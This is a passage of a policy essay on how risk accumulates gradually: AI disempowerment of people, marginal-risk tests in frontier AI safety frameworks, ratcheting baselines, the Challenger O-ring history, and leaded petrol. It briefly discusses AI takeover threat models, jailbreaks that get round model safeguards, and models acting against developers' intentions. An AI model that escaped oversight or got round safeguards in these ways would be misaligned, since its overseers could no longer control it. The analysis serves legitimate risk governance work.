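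Jedlička mainly objects that the account includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. People interpret what is happening to them and respond, often by organising against it, so a society would be unlikely to slide into catastrophe without serious conflict. Expectations alone can change the outcome, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of losing power to AI might likewise provoke political upheaval before AI could take that power.

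Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection in their original paper. They accept that people might notice the danger, but doubt that they could coordinate to stop it, because those who resist would lose out to those who do not. This is a reason to expect that resistance will be difficult, but not that it will fail. Much depends on timing, because workers who strike while employers still need them have leverage they would lack ten years after being replaced.

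It may also be possible to intervene after AI has taken over much of the work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread use of AI to unemployment, and then to people who can't afford basic needs. It places much of the remedy late on that path, in managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs. Payments to people without work could keep unemployment from causing poverty, but would not by themselves restore those people's influence.

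### Slopes that stopped

When the US House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun control measure, in May 1991, supporters announced that they had broken the gun lobby's hold on Congress. In October, the House voted 247 to 177 against banning 13 models of assault weapon. A lobbyist for gun owners said his side had needed the win to show that it still had influence. The defeat in May seems to have given the gun lobby a reason to fight harder, although Congress banned many such weapons three years later.

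Prohibition was reversed more completely. In 1919 the temperance movement won a constitutional amendment against alcohol, with the support of more than two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of state legislatures. Donations to the movement then fell sharply, partly because prominent supporters thought they had won. In 1923 New York repealed its own prohibition law, which showed opponents of Prohibition that they could win too. National repeal followed ten years later.

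These cases support Jedlička's point that one step can provoke resistance to the next. But both began with a public victory that showed the losing side it was in danger, whereas a changed setting in an office assistant gives no such warning.

People can also block a later step in advance. Volokh suggests pairing a concession to one side with a concession to the other, so that neither side gains momentum, or guaranteeing a right that rules out the feared outcome (an example of a fixed limit). In the camera case, the government could buy cameras that do not work with face recognition, which would make it expensive to add later. The firm could similarly license an assistant that cannot connect to its payment system. Anyone who wanted the assistant to pay invoices would then have to ask for a new product and explain why.

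## Judging each release against the previous one

An AI office assistant that pays invoices is a small change from one that already sends email, but a large change from a chatbot. Developers releasing a new model also choose what to compare it with, and they may use a rival's model as well as their own previous one.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Absolute risk is the total probability and size of harm, measured against a fixed reference. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what already exists, and the baseline is the state of affairs against which someone judges the release. If R(b) is the expected harm under baseline b, and R(b + m) is the expected harm once model m is available as well, then:

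marginal risk of m = R(b + m) − R(b)

A model's marginal risk can therefore differ depending on the baseline. Suppose two companies build equally capable models, A and B, either of which could help someone carry out a serious attack. The chance of an attack depends on which tools people can use (the figures are invented).

| Tools available | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| Those of 2021 | 1.0% |
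| Those of 2021 and model A | 2.8% |
| Those of 2021 and model B | 2.8% |
| Those of 2021 and both models | 3.0% |

Model A is already on the market when the developer of model B decides whether to release it. B would add 0.2 percentage points to the risk with A available, but 1.8 points to the risk in 2021. If the developer's limit is 0.5 points, it will release B if it uses today's market as the baseline, but not if it uses 2021.

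Both figures are correct. Most people who would misuse B could misuse A instead, so releasing B makes little difference. But once B is out, A's developer can likewise argue that withdrawing A would lower the risk by only 0.2 points. Each company can truthfully claim that its own model accounts for 0.2 points, but the two models together account for 2.0, so neither company's calculation includes the other 1.6.

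### The test's origin in the debate on open-weight models

The marginal-risk test became prominent in a debate about open-weight models, which worried critics because a developer cannot monitor or recall weights that people have downloaded. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, an earlier policy brief had invited people to judge the risk of open models relative to closed models or existing technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this advice into a procedure with six steps:

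1. Specify the threat.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Criminals already write fraudulent emails, and mail filters already stop many of them, whether a person or a model wrote them. To show that an open model is dangerous because of email fraud, a critic would have to show that more fraud would succeed because criminals could download the model. If it adds nothing to what they already have, releasing it does little harm. Withholding it would also sacrifice benefits that Kapoor and colleagues attribute to open models, such as innovation, competition and transparency.

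A claim that a release adds little risk still needs evidence. Kapoor and colleagues found the existing research insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) also points out that the six steps set no exact criteria for the assessment, so an analyst could follow all six, find that a release adds 5 per cent to the risk, and still not know whether that is too much.

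A comparison made on the day of release can also become outdated. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with enhanced reasoning. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if such a model remains vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round its safeguards. Users can also weaken its protections by training it further. The framework therefore recommends explicit triggers for new evaluations. It reserves the most intensive testing for open-weight releases that are more capable than the best closed models, where attackers have no equally capable alternative.

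### How a limit on each release can fail to limit the total

Suppose a rule allows each new model to carry up to 10 per cent more risk than the best model on the market. If the best model carries 1 unit of risk, the next may carry 1.1, and the one after that 1.21. When every developer uses the whole allowance:

risk after n releases = initial risk × 1.1^n

Three developers that each release four models a year will make 24 releases in two years. If they take turns and each release raises the risk by 10 per cent over the previous one, the risk multiplies by 1.1^24, or about 9.85. A yearly chance of disaster of 0.1 per cent becomes almost 1 per cent, even though every release complies with the rule.

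Each developer has made only eight of those releases, which would have multiplied the risk by about 2.14 if it had been alone in the market. The increase would also be the same if all three always released on the same day and compared their models with the best of the previous quarter. The total increase in risk that the rule permits therefore varies greatly with how many companies there are and when they release their models.

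A developer can also comply by splitting a step in two. A model with 20 per cent more risk than the best on the market would fail the test. But the developer could pass twice by first releasing an intermediate version with about 9.5 per cent more risk, then the full model, which carries about 9.5 per cent more than the intermediate version. By the same method, a developer could double the risk in eight releases. Splitting the step may have some value as a precaution if the developer waits long enough between versions to learn how people use them, but releasing them a week apart achieves little beyond compliance.

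The rule sets only a maximum, so actual risk could grow more slowly than it allows, or fall, for example because defences improve. But the baseline rises easily and is hard to lower. One risky model is enough to raise it, even if later releases are safer. It falls only if the risky model goes out of use, and people can keep copies of an open-weight model indefinitely.

Testing makes the problem worse, because small increases are hard to detect. Suppose people complete a dangerous task in 20 per cent of attempts with the old model and 22 per cent with the new one, a relative increase of 10 per cent. Testers would need about 6,500 attempts with each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A company that makes a few hundred attempts with each could honestly report no significant increase for 24 releases in a row. The remedy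 is to compare the latest model with the first, as Kagan suggested doing with the settings of the torture machine.

### What developers allow themselves when rivals are less careful

OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to assess a model's biological and chemical capabilities and a moving one to assess its safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so other companies' releases don't change the baseline. But when OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether such a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from comparable models that other companies have deployed.

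A separate clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards. It applies if another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. (High capabilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical ones create a meaningful risk of new routes. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.) OpenAI must be able to confirm rigorously that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if:

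- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change; and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a sentence in which OpenAI said that it "may adjust our requirements" after a rival's release. The conditions right after that sentence in OpenAI's announcement prevent the company from leading a decline in standards, but allow it to follow one. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 in 100 attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 90, OpenAI could go down to 91, but no lower. If all developers followed the same rule, none could fall below the least careful of them. But a developer with no such rule could then go down to 80, and the others could follow it to 81.

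The condition about overall risk may offer less protection than it seems. If OpenAI measures the increase from the level of risk after the rival's release, the baseline already includes much of the danger, so weaker safeguards on a similar model add little. The condition also depends heavily on the word "meaningfully", because OpenAI judges for itself which increases are too small to matter.

On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its model Astra had neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In the 2025 text, OpenAI had expected to update the framework again before any model reached a Critical level. But when it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, it still linked to the April 2025 announcement for the framework. The competitor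 clause therefore seems to have been in force then.

Google considers its rivals' models more routinely. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) allows staff who assess the remaining risk of misuse to consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a similarly capable public model has few safeguards. It may also accept weaker protection against the theft of a model's weights if that protection matches what other developers apply to similar models. The framework does not require Google to announce such a decision or to remain more careful than the rival.

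Google's list of factors for judging deployment safeguards against misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions, omits comparison with other public models. This makes sense because a fault in a rival's model does not make Google's own model safer, whereas an attacker who has one model may not need another. Google does allow the comparison for misalignment when judging protection against theft.

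OpenAI says Meta's framework helped inform its five criteria for which capabilities to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it in the same way with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve safety frameworks and found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors. They warn that this could allow the whole industry to weaken its standards over time. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 also ties pausing to the company's lead over competitors.

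### Objections to the marginal-risk test

Some critics reject the test altogether. Suppose a laboratory's poor security gives it a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. Nobody would think its conduct acceptable just because another laboratory was equally careless, and the critics see no reason to treat AI companies differently.

The example is a good objection to comparing one organisation with another, but a weaker one to marginal risk as defined above. If the two laboratories' accidents are independent, the first laboratory still adds 0.99 percentage points to the monthly chance of at least one accident, almost as much as if it were alone. It would therefore fail a correct assessment of marginal risk. The calculation is reassuring only when someone else would probably cause the harm anyway, as with models A and B.

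The critics also point out that only about three to ten companies develop frontier models, so one company's share might be a tenth to a third of the total risk. If the total is a substantial chance of human extinction, even a tenth is far too much. The reply is that such a catastrophe may be overdetermined, meaning any one of several companies would be enough to cause it. One company's marginal risk can then be much smaller than an equal share.

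Suppose each of three developers has an independent 80 per cent chance of building a system able to kill everyone. The first to succeed determines the outcome, and its system has a 90 per cent chance of being unsafe. With one developer, the chance of catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. A second raises it to 86.4 per cent and a third to 89.28 per cent. The third developer adds only 2.88 points, less than a thirtieth of the total. This calculation corrects the critics' arithmetic, but it makes the test look worse as a way to control risk, because any one of the three could argue that leaving would lower the total by less than 3 points, even though the risk would fall to zero if all three left.

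The companies' risks may also be correlated, because they all use similar technology. All their models may fail, or none may, depending on whether the shared training method is safe. Another company that uses the same method then adds little risk. But a new competitor may also cause the others to take more risks, and a calculation that treats their behaviour as fixed leaves out this effect.

The same limitation applies to a company that is thinking of stopping. If the danger is great enough, each company may prefer to stop if the others do too, which game theorists call a stag hunt. Each then needs assurance that the others will stop, and one company's public commitment could make the rest more willing to do so. If the danger is smaller, each may prefer to continue even if the others stop, as in a prisoner's dilemma, so they would need an enforceable agreement. A company that measures only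 the direct effect of its own models will overlook both the influence its commitment could have and the possible need for an agreement.

Defenders reply that safety-minded developers usually justify their work by saying it improves the chances of a good outcome, not that it adds only a little risk. For example, they may believe their research makes other companies' models safer. If the developers are right, their marginal risk is negative. Critics answer that they object to using marginal risk as an accepted standard for the industry, whatever any one company's motives.

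Whether marginal risk is the right measure depends largely on who is making the decision. A company that cannot influence its rivals needs to know what its own release would change, which is what marginal risk measures. A regulator, or a group of companies that can agree on a rule, can affect all the releases at once, so the relevant difference in the example of A and B is the full 2.0 points between having both models and having neither.

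### Ways to stop the ratchet

A fixed reference stops the baseline from rising. If every model in the series of 24 had to carry less than twice the original risk, the seventh could be released at 1.95 times that risk, but the eighth would exceed the limit at 2.14 times. Splitting a step in two would not avoid the limit, because both halves would have to meet it. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 uses a fixed reference, as does Google's comparison of the added harm from misuse with a world without generative AI. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on the capability of superintelligence relative to people, another reference that rivals' releases do not raise.

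But a fixed reference can become outdated as defences improve. It can also block model B while A remains available, which denies B's users large benefits and makes others only slightly safer. And it does not limit the number of models, so total risk can still grow as more models that meet the limit come into use.

A cumulative risk budget covers this gap by limiting the risk of all models together. Each model uses part of the budget when it is released and more every year it stays in use. It is hard to decide how much of the budget each developer has used. If regulators count A and B in order of release, they attribute 1.8 points to the first and 0.2 to the second, though the models are equally dangerous. Averaging over both possible orders attributes 1.0 point to each, which seems fairer. But imposing this method would require authority over both companies, and over developers in other countries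 as well.

Regulators could instead limit how fast the total risk grows. If it could rise by no more than 10 per cent a year, however many releases there were, it would be at most 21 per cent higher after two years, compared with 885 per cent under the original rule. Splitting a release or adding a developer would not increase the allowance, and society would have more time to adapt. However, the risk could still double about every seven years, so regulators would also need to cap the total. They would still have to decide how to share the allowance among companies.

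Google has a partial safeguard against a single company splitting a large increase into smaller updates. To decide whether a new version needs a full assessment, it compares that version with the last one that had one, which may be several releases old. Two updates of 9.5 per cent would therefore count as one increase of about 20 per cent. Google also considers whether the increase undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, which is a matter of judgement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, objects that the company does not specify who can block a deployment or when outside experts would take part.

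OpenAI's rules cover any updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that its existing safeguards do not address. But when OpenAI fine-tunes a model that is below the High threshold, the new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. Staff could miss a series of small increases if they compared each version only with the one before.

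Setting an absolute limit means deciding how much risk is acceptable, which companies have mostly avoided. Every company that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25 per cent for defining its risk tolerance, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit tolerance would make any later weakening visible.

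Giving two models the same tests is much easier than estimating the total chance of a disaster, which may partly explain the appeal of marginal comparisons. A developer could keep this advantage by testing every new model against one old model that serves as a permanent reference. It would have to record the old model's original results, because people keep finding ways to get better performance from existing models. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound. If the developer retested the old model with better methods and replaced its original score, the baseline would start to rise again.

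## How organisations come to accept more risk than they first allowed

A baseline can also rise inside a single organisation when staff judge each new fault against the last one they tolerated. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation comes to treat departures from its own standard as normal because no disaster has followed. Her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger popularised the idea, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Hot gas escaping through a joint in one of its booster rockets caused Challenger to break apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

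### How burnt seals became acceptable

Each booster consisted of steel segments, and two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between them. The primary ring was supposed to hold back the gas, with the secondary ring as backup. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the original standard allowed no damage to them. NASA also required most shuttle systems to be fail-safe, meaning that one failure must not prevent the mission from ending safely.

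The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes what happened to both standards. In a 1977 test, the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of closing, which could leave the backup ring loose. A NASA engineer called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged, but Thiokol doubted the problem was serious. NASA kept the basic design, with larger rings and a tighter fit.

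| When | What NASA and Thiokol learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary ring | No one reported it to the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 to March 1983 | Tests showed that the backup might not work once the joint had opened | NASA stopped classifying the joint as having a backup, then waived the fail-safe rule for it |
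| February 1984 | Gas damaged primary rings in two joints on one flight | They calculated that damage could not exceed 0.090 inches, and accepted it because a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, soot got past primary rings and heat reached a backup | Thiokol called this "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| June 1985 | A primary ring from an April flight had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed, and gas had damaged its backup | NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

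By 1984, the limit on damage to the shuttle's O-rings had moved from none to 0.090 inches, only about 5 per cent below what a ring had survived in the laboratory. A ring inspected in June 1985 had lost almost twice the calculated maximum. NASA and Thiokol decided that the calculation applied only to rings that sealed, and that this one had been faulty from the start. They said the leak test before launch had failed to detect the fault, and they raised the test pressure.

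But the leak test contributed to the damage by blowing holes in the putty that shielded the rings. The holes directed jets of hot gas at the rings. When NASA doubled the test pressure for the joints at the boosters' nozzles, the share of flights with problems there rose from 12 to 56 per cent. When it doubled the pressure again, the share reached 88 per cent. As rings came back damaged more often, the damage seemed more normal. Mulloy knew that the test could cause holes, but he valued the assurance that each primary ring could seal.

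### Why the people involved thought it was safe

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, because NASA treated each safe return as a reason to lower its standard. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. But a shuttle with a 10 per cent chance of disaster on each flight would still complete 24 flights safely about 8 per cent of the time.

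Vaughan's *System Effects* gives a more sympathetic account. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which convinced engineers they had fixed the problem. They did not expect very unusual damage to recur, and when damage became common they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. NASA stopped flights for faults it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. But it needed to keep to its schedule to secure funding from Congress, and did not stop for an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

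The Commission blamed managers for failing to pass on warnings. Vaughan replies that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem, but senior officials relied on the project teams to tell them how serious it was. There is evidence for both views. NASA headquarters received a detailed briefing on the O-rings in August 1985. But the officials in charge of Challenger's last launch did not know about the launch constraint or its six consecutive waivers. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis named cold as a concern, but it reached the top-level review as a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

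NASA replaced managers and reorganised its safety work after the accident, but lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 after years of accepting damage from falling foam. Vaughan points out that NASA's new safety office never got the direct authority the Commission recommended, and that local safety offices still got their money from the activities they oversaw.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall as low as 18°F (−8°C) overnight. The coldest joint on any previous flight had been at 53°F (12°C). Boisjoly was one of the Thiokol engineers who told NASA by telephone that evening that cold rubber would seal the joint more slowly. In *Telecon Meeting*, he recalls that he opposed the launch because of what he had seen when he inspected the boosters from that earlier cold flight. Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F.

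Testimony to the Presidential Commission describes what followed. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation not to launch, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the reasoning NASA had relied on to fly since 1982. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting. Then a senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended the launch.

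Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that its rockets were ready. That night, he and his colleagues had tried to prove that the rocket would fail, but could not. NASA asked Boisjoly for figures, but he had none that were conclusive. Soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C), which seemed to count against his explanation.

The flight records contained better evidence than anyone presented. The managers looked only at the flights with damage, which had taken place at a wide range of temperatures. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line between cold and warm flights comes from the same data.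 Challenger's joints were at about 31°F (−1°C) at launch.

Even the limit the engineers proposed shows how far the standard had moved. They had come to consider 53°F the lowest safe temperature, although on the flight at that temperature soot had got past primary rings and heat had reached a backup.

Lund's own account confirms that the burden of proof had moved from those who wanted to launch to those who wanted to wait, though participants disagree about the tone of the meeting. Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that the way that night had been portrayed was misleading at best, and Lund and his superior remembered a calm discussion of the facts.

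### Cost, workload and the safety boundary

Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) offers a more general model, in which people have some freedom to choose how they do a job, within three boundaries. If they spend too much, the organisation fails financially. If they take on too much, the workload becomes unbearable. If they take too many shortcuts, they cause an accident. Managers push them to spend less and they naturally look for ways to reduce their workload, so over time they drift towards an accident. This can happen without anyone being reckless, because people constantly try small variations and keep the ones that save money or effort.

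Extra safeguards can make the drift harder to notice. Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards, each of which stops 90 per cent of dangerous errors. If staff make 50 such errors a year, an accident will happen about once every 20 years. If one safeguard stops working, the risk is ten times as high, but there is still about a 60 per cent chance of a year without an accident. Staff may conclude that they never needed the failed safeguard, while another department may be relaxing one of the other two.

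Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. Different people had decided its design, loads, passenger numbers, schedule and docking procedure. Each was trying to work efficiently, and none could easily see how the decisions would combine.

Rasmussen drew on reports of disasters, which leave out organisations that drifted for years without an accident or that noticed and turned back. His model is therefore better at explaining how drift can happen than at predicting how often it ends in disaster. He warns that a wider safety margin alone may not help, because people adapt and use it up. Safety campaigns work only while they counteract the pressure to save money. He prefers to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it. That is difficult for an AI developer that does not know which combination of capability and permissions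 would be dangerous.

### Near misses that look like successes

Experiments help explain why a lucky escape can encourage people to take more risk. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space project that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one who failed.

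In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave participants information about the risk of failure and gave some of them an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read the extra paragraph were more likely to choose the risky option. The same odds worried them less, though they did not necessarily think failure had become less likely.

It can be rational to feel safer after a success, but a near miss is also evidence of danger. Suppose engineers think a rocket's design is equally likely to be good, with a 1 per cent chance of failure on each flight, or bad, with a 10 per cent chance. After one safe flight, the probability that it is bad falls slightly, from 50 to about 48 per cent. Now suppose that half of the bad rockets that return safely have burnt seals, compared with one in twenty of the good ones. If this rocket returns with burnt seals, the probability that it is bad rises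 to about 90 per cent. Engineers who record only the safe return will become slightly more confident in the design, although the burnt seals should make them much more worried.

Near misses can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret them. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about a house and a cruise threatened by hurricanes, and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took more risk when they saw an earlier escape as a disaster that did not happen, but took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Suppose the office assistant emails a confidential file to a mistyped address that turns out not to exist. The firm may extend the assistant's permissions if it records this as an email that failed to arrive, but is more likely to restrict them if it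 records it as a leak that only luck prevented.

Most of these decisions were about imaginary situations, so the participants had little to lose. But Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from 1978 suggesting that people who had escaped flood damage by luck were more willing to let their insurance lapse.

### Drift and revision at AI companies

A company that changes its safety rules may have good reasons. The change is more likely to be justified, rather than drift, if the company announced it, had new evidence about the danger, and acted before the old rule would have applied. NASA's 1982 decision to stop counting on the backup ring was justified, because it followed new tests and made the official classification more severe. The waiver NASA approved in March 1983 was not justified. It came less than a week before a flight, and two officials later told the Commission that it was meant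 to let that flight go ahead, though the official who signed it denied this.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In version 3.0, published in February 2026, it made pausing depend on its lead over competitors. One argument for this change is that a company that stops while equally capable rivals continue may lose its influence without making anyone much safer. The counterargument is that companies are most tempted to neglect safety in a close race, so the new condition removes the pledge when it is most needed.

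Anthropic's revision is better described as an open decision to accept more risk in some circumstances than as normalisation of deviance. By contrast, the shift at NASA was gradual, and many people there believed they were still meeting the standard. A rival's progress is evidence about what a pause would achieve, but it does not make Anthropic's own models safer. It is also hard to tell whether the old pledge would soon have applied, because Anthropic itself judged whether its safety measures were keeping up.

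Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for Opus 5.5 in its system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. A company that was normalising deviance would be more likely to keep the same label while accepting worse results. But the new label could reflect a riskier model, better tests or a stricter assessor, and it protects people only if it leads to stronger safeguards. NASA also gave the space shuttle's O-ring joint a more severe classification in 1982, but continued to fly the shuttle.

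Developers have also tightened their standards. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require them, although it had not shown that it was. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted weaker protection, unlike at Thiokol the night before the launch. OpenAI paused some of its work after the agent incidents of 2026. It was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework when Astra reached the Critical threshold. The new version might be stricter or looser, but the timing is a reason to compare it closely with the old one.

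Published documents cannot show whether staff follow the rules. The paperwork certifying that Challenger was ready for its last flight was several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problem. The Commission discovered the constraint and its waivers from internal records and testimony. Similarly, an AI company could keep a strict published policy while its managers regularly granted exceptions, or relax the policy while its staff stayed as careful as before. To tell the difference, an outside investigator would need to see the limits staff set before each test, any exceptions managers later granted, and the objections those managers overruled.

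## Lead, antibiotics and refrigerants: hazards that built up through gradual adoption

Engineers could inspect the burnt rubber from Challenger's damaged seals. With some other technologies, the harm is not visible in any single use and becomes clear only once almost everyone depends on them. Leaded petrol, antibiotics and the refrigerants called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are well-documented cases. For each, it helps to ask whether anyone could have seen the harm in one use, how long the delay was, who could have stopped it, and what depended on the technology by then.

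### Leaded petrol

In 1921, researchers at General Motors found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking, which let carmakers build more powerful ones. Lead was already well known to be poisonous. In October 1922, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably collect in busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) recounts that the official whose division would have investigated objected that a study might take a year. He thought ordinary use of the fuel should show whether it was dangerous, an early version of the argument that people can learn about a technology's risks by deploying it.

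The first disaster came in manufacturing. In October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned the fuel. According to Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, it had gone on sale on 1 February 1923, and its makers suspended sales on 5 May 1925, after distributing about 300 million gallons. (Rosner and Markowitz place the suspension at the end of a government conference on 20 May.)

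After the conference, the Surgeon General appointed a committee of Howell and six other experts to investigate. They relied on a study of 252 men. Of these, 134 drove cars or worked in garages that used leaded petrol, 57 did the same jobs with unleaded petrol, and 61 worked in factories with heavy lead dust. The drivers had used the fuel for only about two years. In January 1926, the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban on leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its use. It also warned that widespread use might create very different conditions, and that even small amounts of lead stored in the body might eventually cause disease. It urged the government to continue the research. Rosner and Markowitz report that the government never did, and that the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, took over the studies.

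Leaded petrol faced something close to a go or no-go decision, because sales had stopped and independent experts considered whether they should resume. But the experts based their judgment on a small trial, and they approved the fuel on the assumption that someone would keep checking it as its use grew.

One tankful of leaded petrol did no visible harm. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told the conference that many Americans already carried lead in their bodies from their work. A house painter whose body was barely excreting lead as fast as he absorbed it might fall ill from a little more. Henderson also predicted that conditions would worsen so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the government noticed. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who also advised Ethyl, replied that 27 months of sales should have been enough to reveal any poisonings.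 But slow poisoning could take longer than that to appear, so the lack of known cases was weak evidence of safety.

*Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* reports that the first convincing evidence that relatively low exposure to lead reduces children's IQ came in 1979, 56 years after leaded petrol went on sale. By then there was almost no unexposed group left. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that in a survey from 1976 to 1980, 99.8 per cent of young American children had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level at which World Health Organization guidelines now call for intervention.

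McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that more than 170 million living Americans had high lead exposure as young children. They estimate the total loss at about 824 million IQ points as of 2015, or roughly 2.6 points per American. These figures are modelled, but they illustrate Holtcamp's (2012) point in *Brain Tax* that an effect doctors would call insignificant in one child can be a heavy burden across a population.

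Hardly anyone in the federal government could have stopped the sale of leaded petrol. Henderson pointed out that the Surgeon General could neither ban the fuel nor spend public money on an investigation without an act of Congress, although the government did have such powers over food. Cities and states could ban it, and some did for a time. The manufacturers could also have stopped selling it. Kovarik's *Ethyl* (2005) shows that they knew alcohol and benzene also prevented knocking, though they told the public there was no alternative. In 1923, Thomas Midgley of General Motors calculated that leaded petrol could earn about $36 million a year.

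By the 1970s, refineries and most cars relied on lead in petrol. In 1973 the US government ordered refiners to reduce it, and sales of leaded petrol for road use in the US ended in 1996. Over roughly the two decades before sales ended, average lead levels in young children's blood fell from 16.5 to 3.6 micrograms per decilitre. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reports that 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002. Algeria, the last country to use it, stopped in July 2021.

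### Antibiotic resistance

An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of this danger in his Nobel lecture of December 1945, *Penicillin*, before most people could buy the drug. He said that people who treated themselves might take too little and breed resistant microbes. He added that microbes were easy to make resistant in the laboratory and that the same thing had occasionally happened in patients. ReAct's *The discovery of antibiotics* dates the first observed case of penicillin resistance to 1947.

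So the first evidence came early, and ignorance does not explain what followed. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a one in five chance that a very sick child has a bacterial infection. An antibiotic could save the child's life. The extra resistance it causes is tiny, no one can observe it at the bedside, and most of the harm falls on strangers. Almost any parent would want the prescription. As with Kagan's chickens, each course of antibiotics accounts for a small share of the total harm, but the doctor has little reason to count it.

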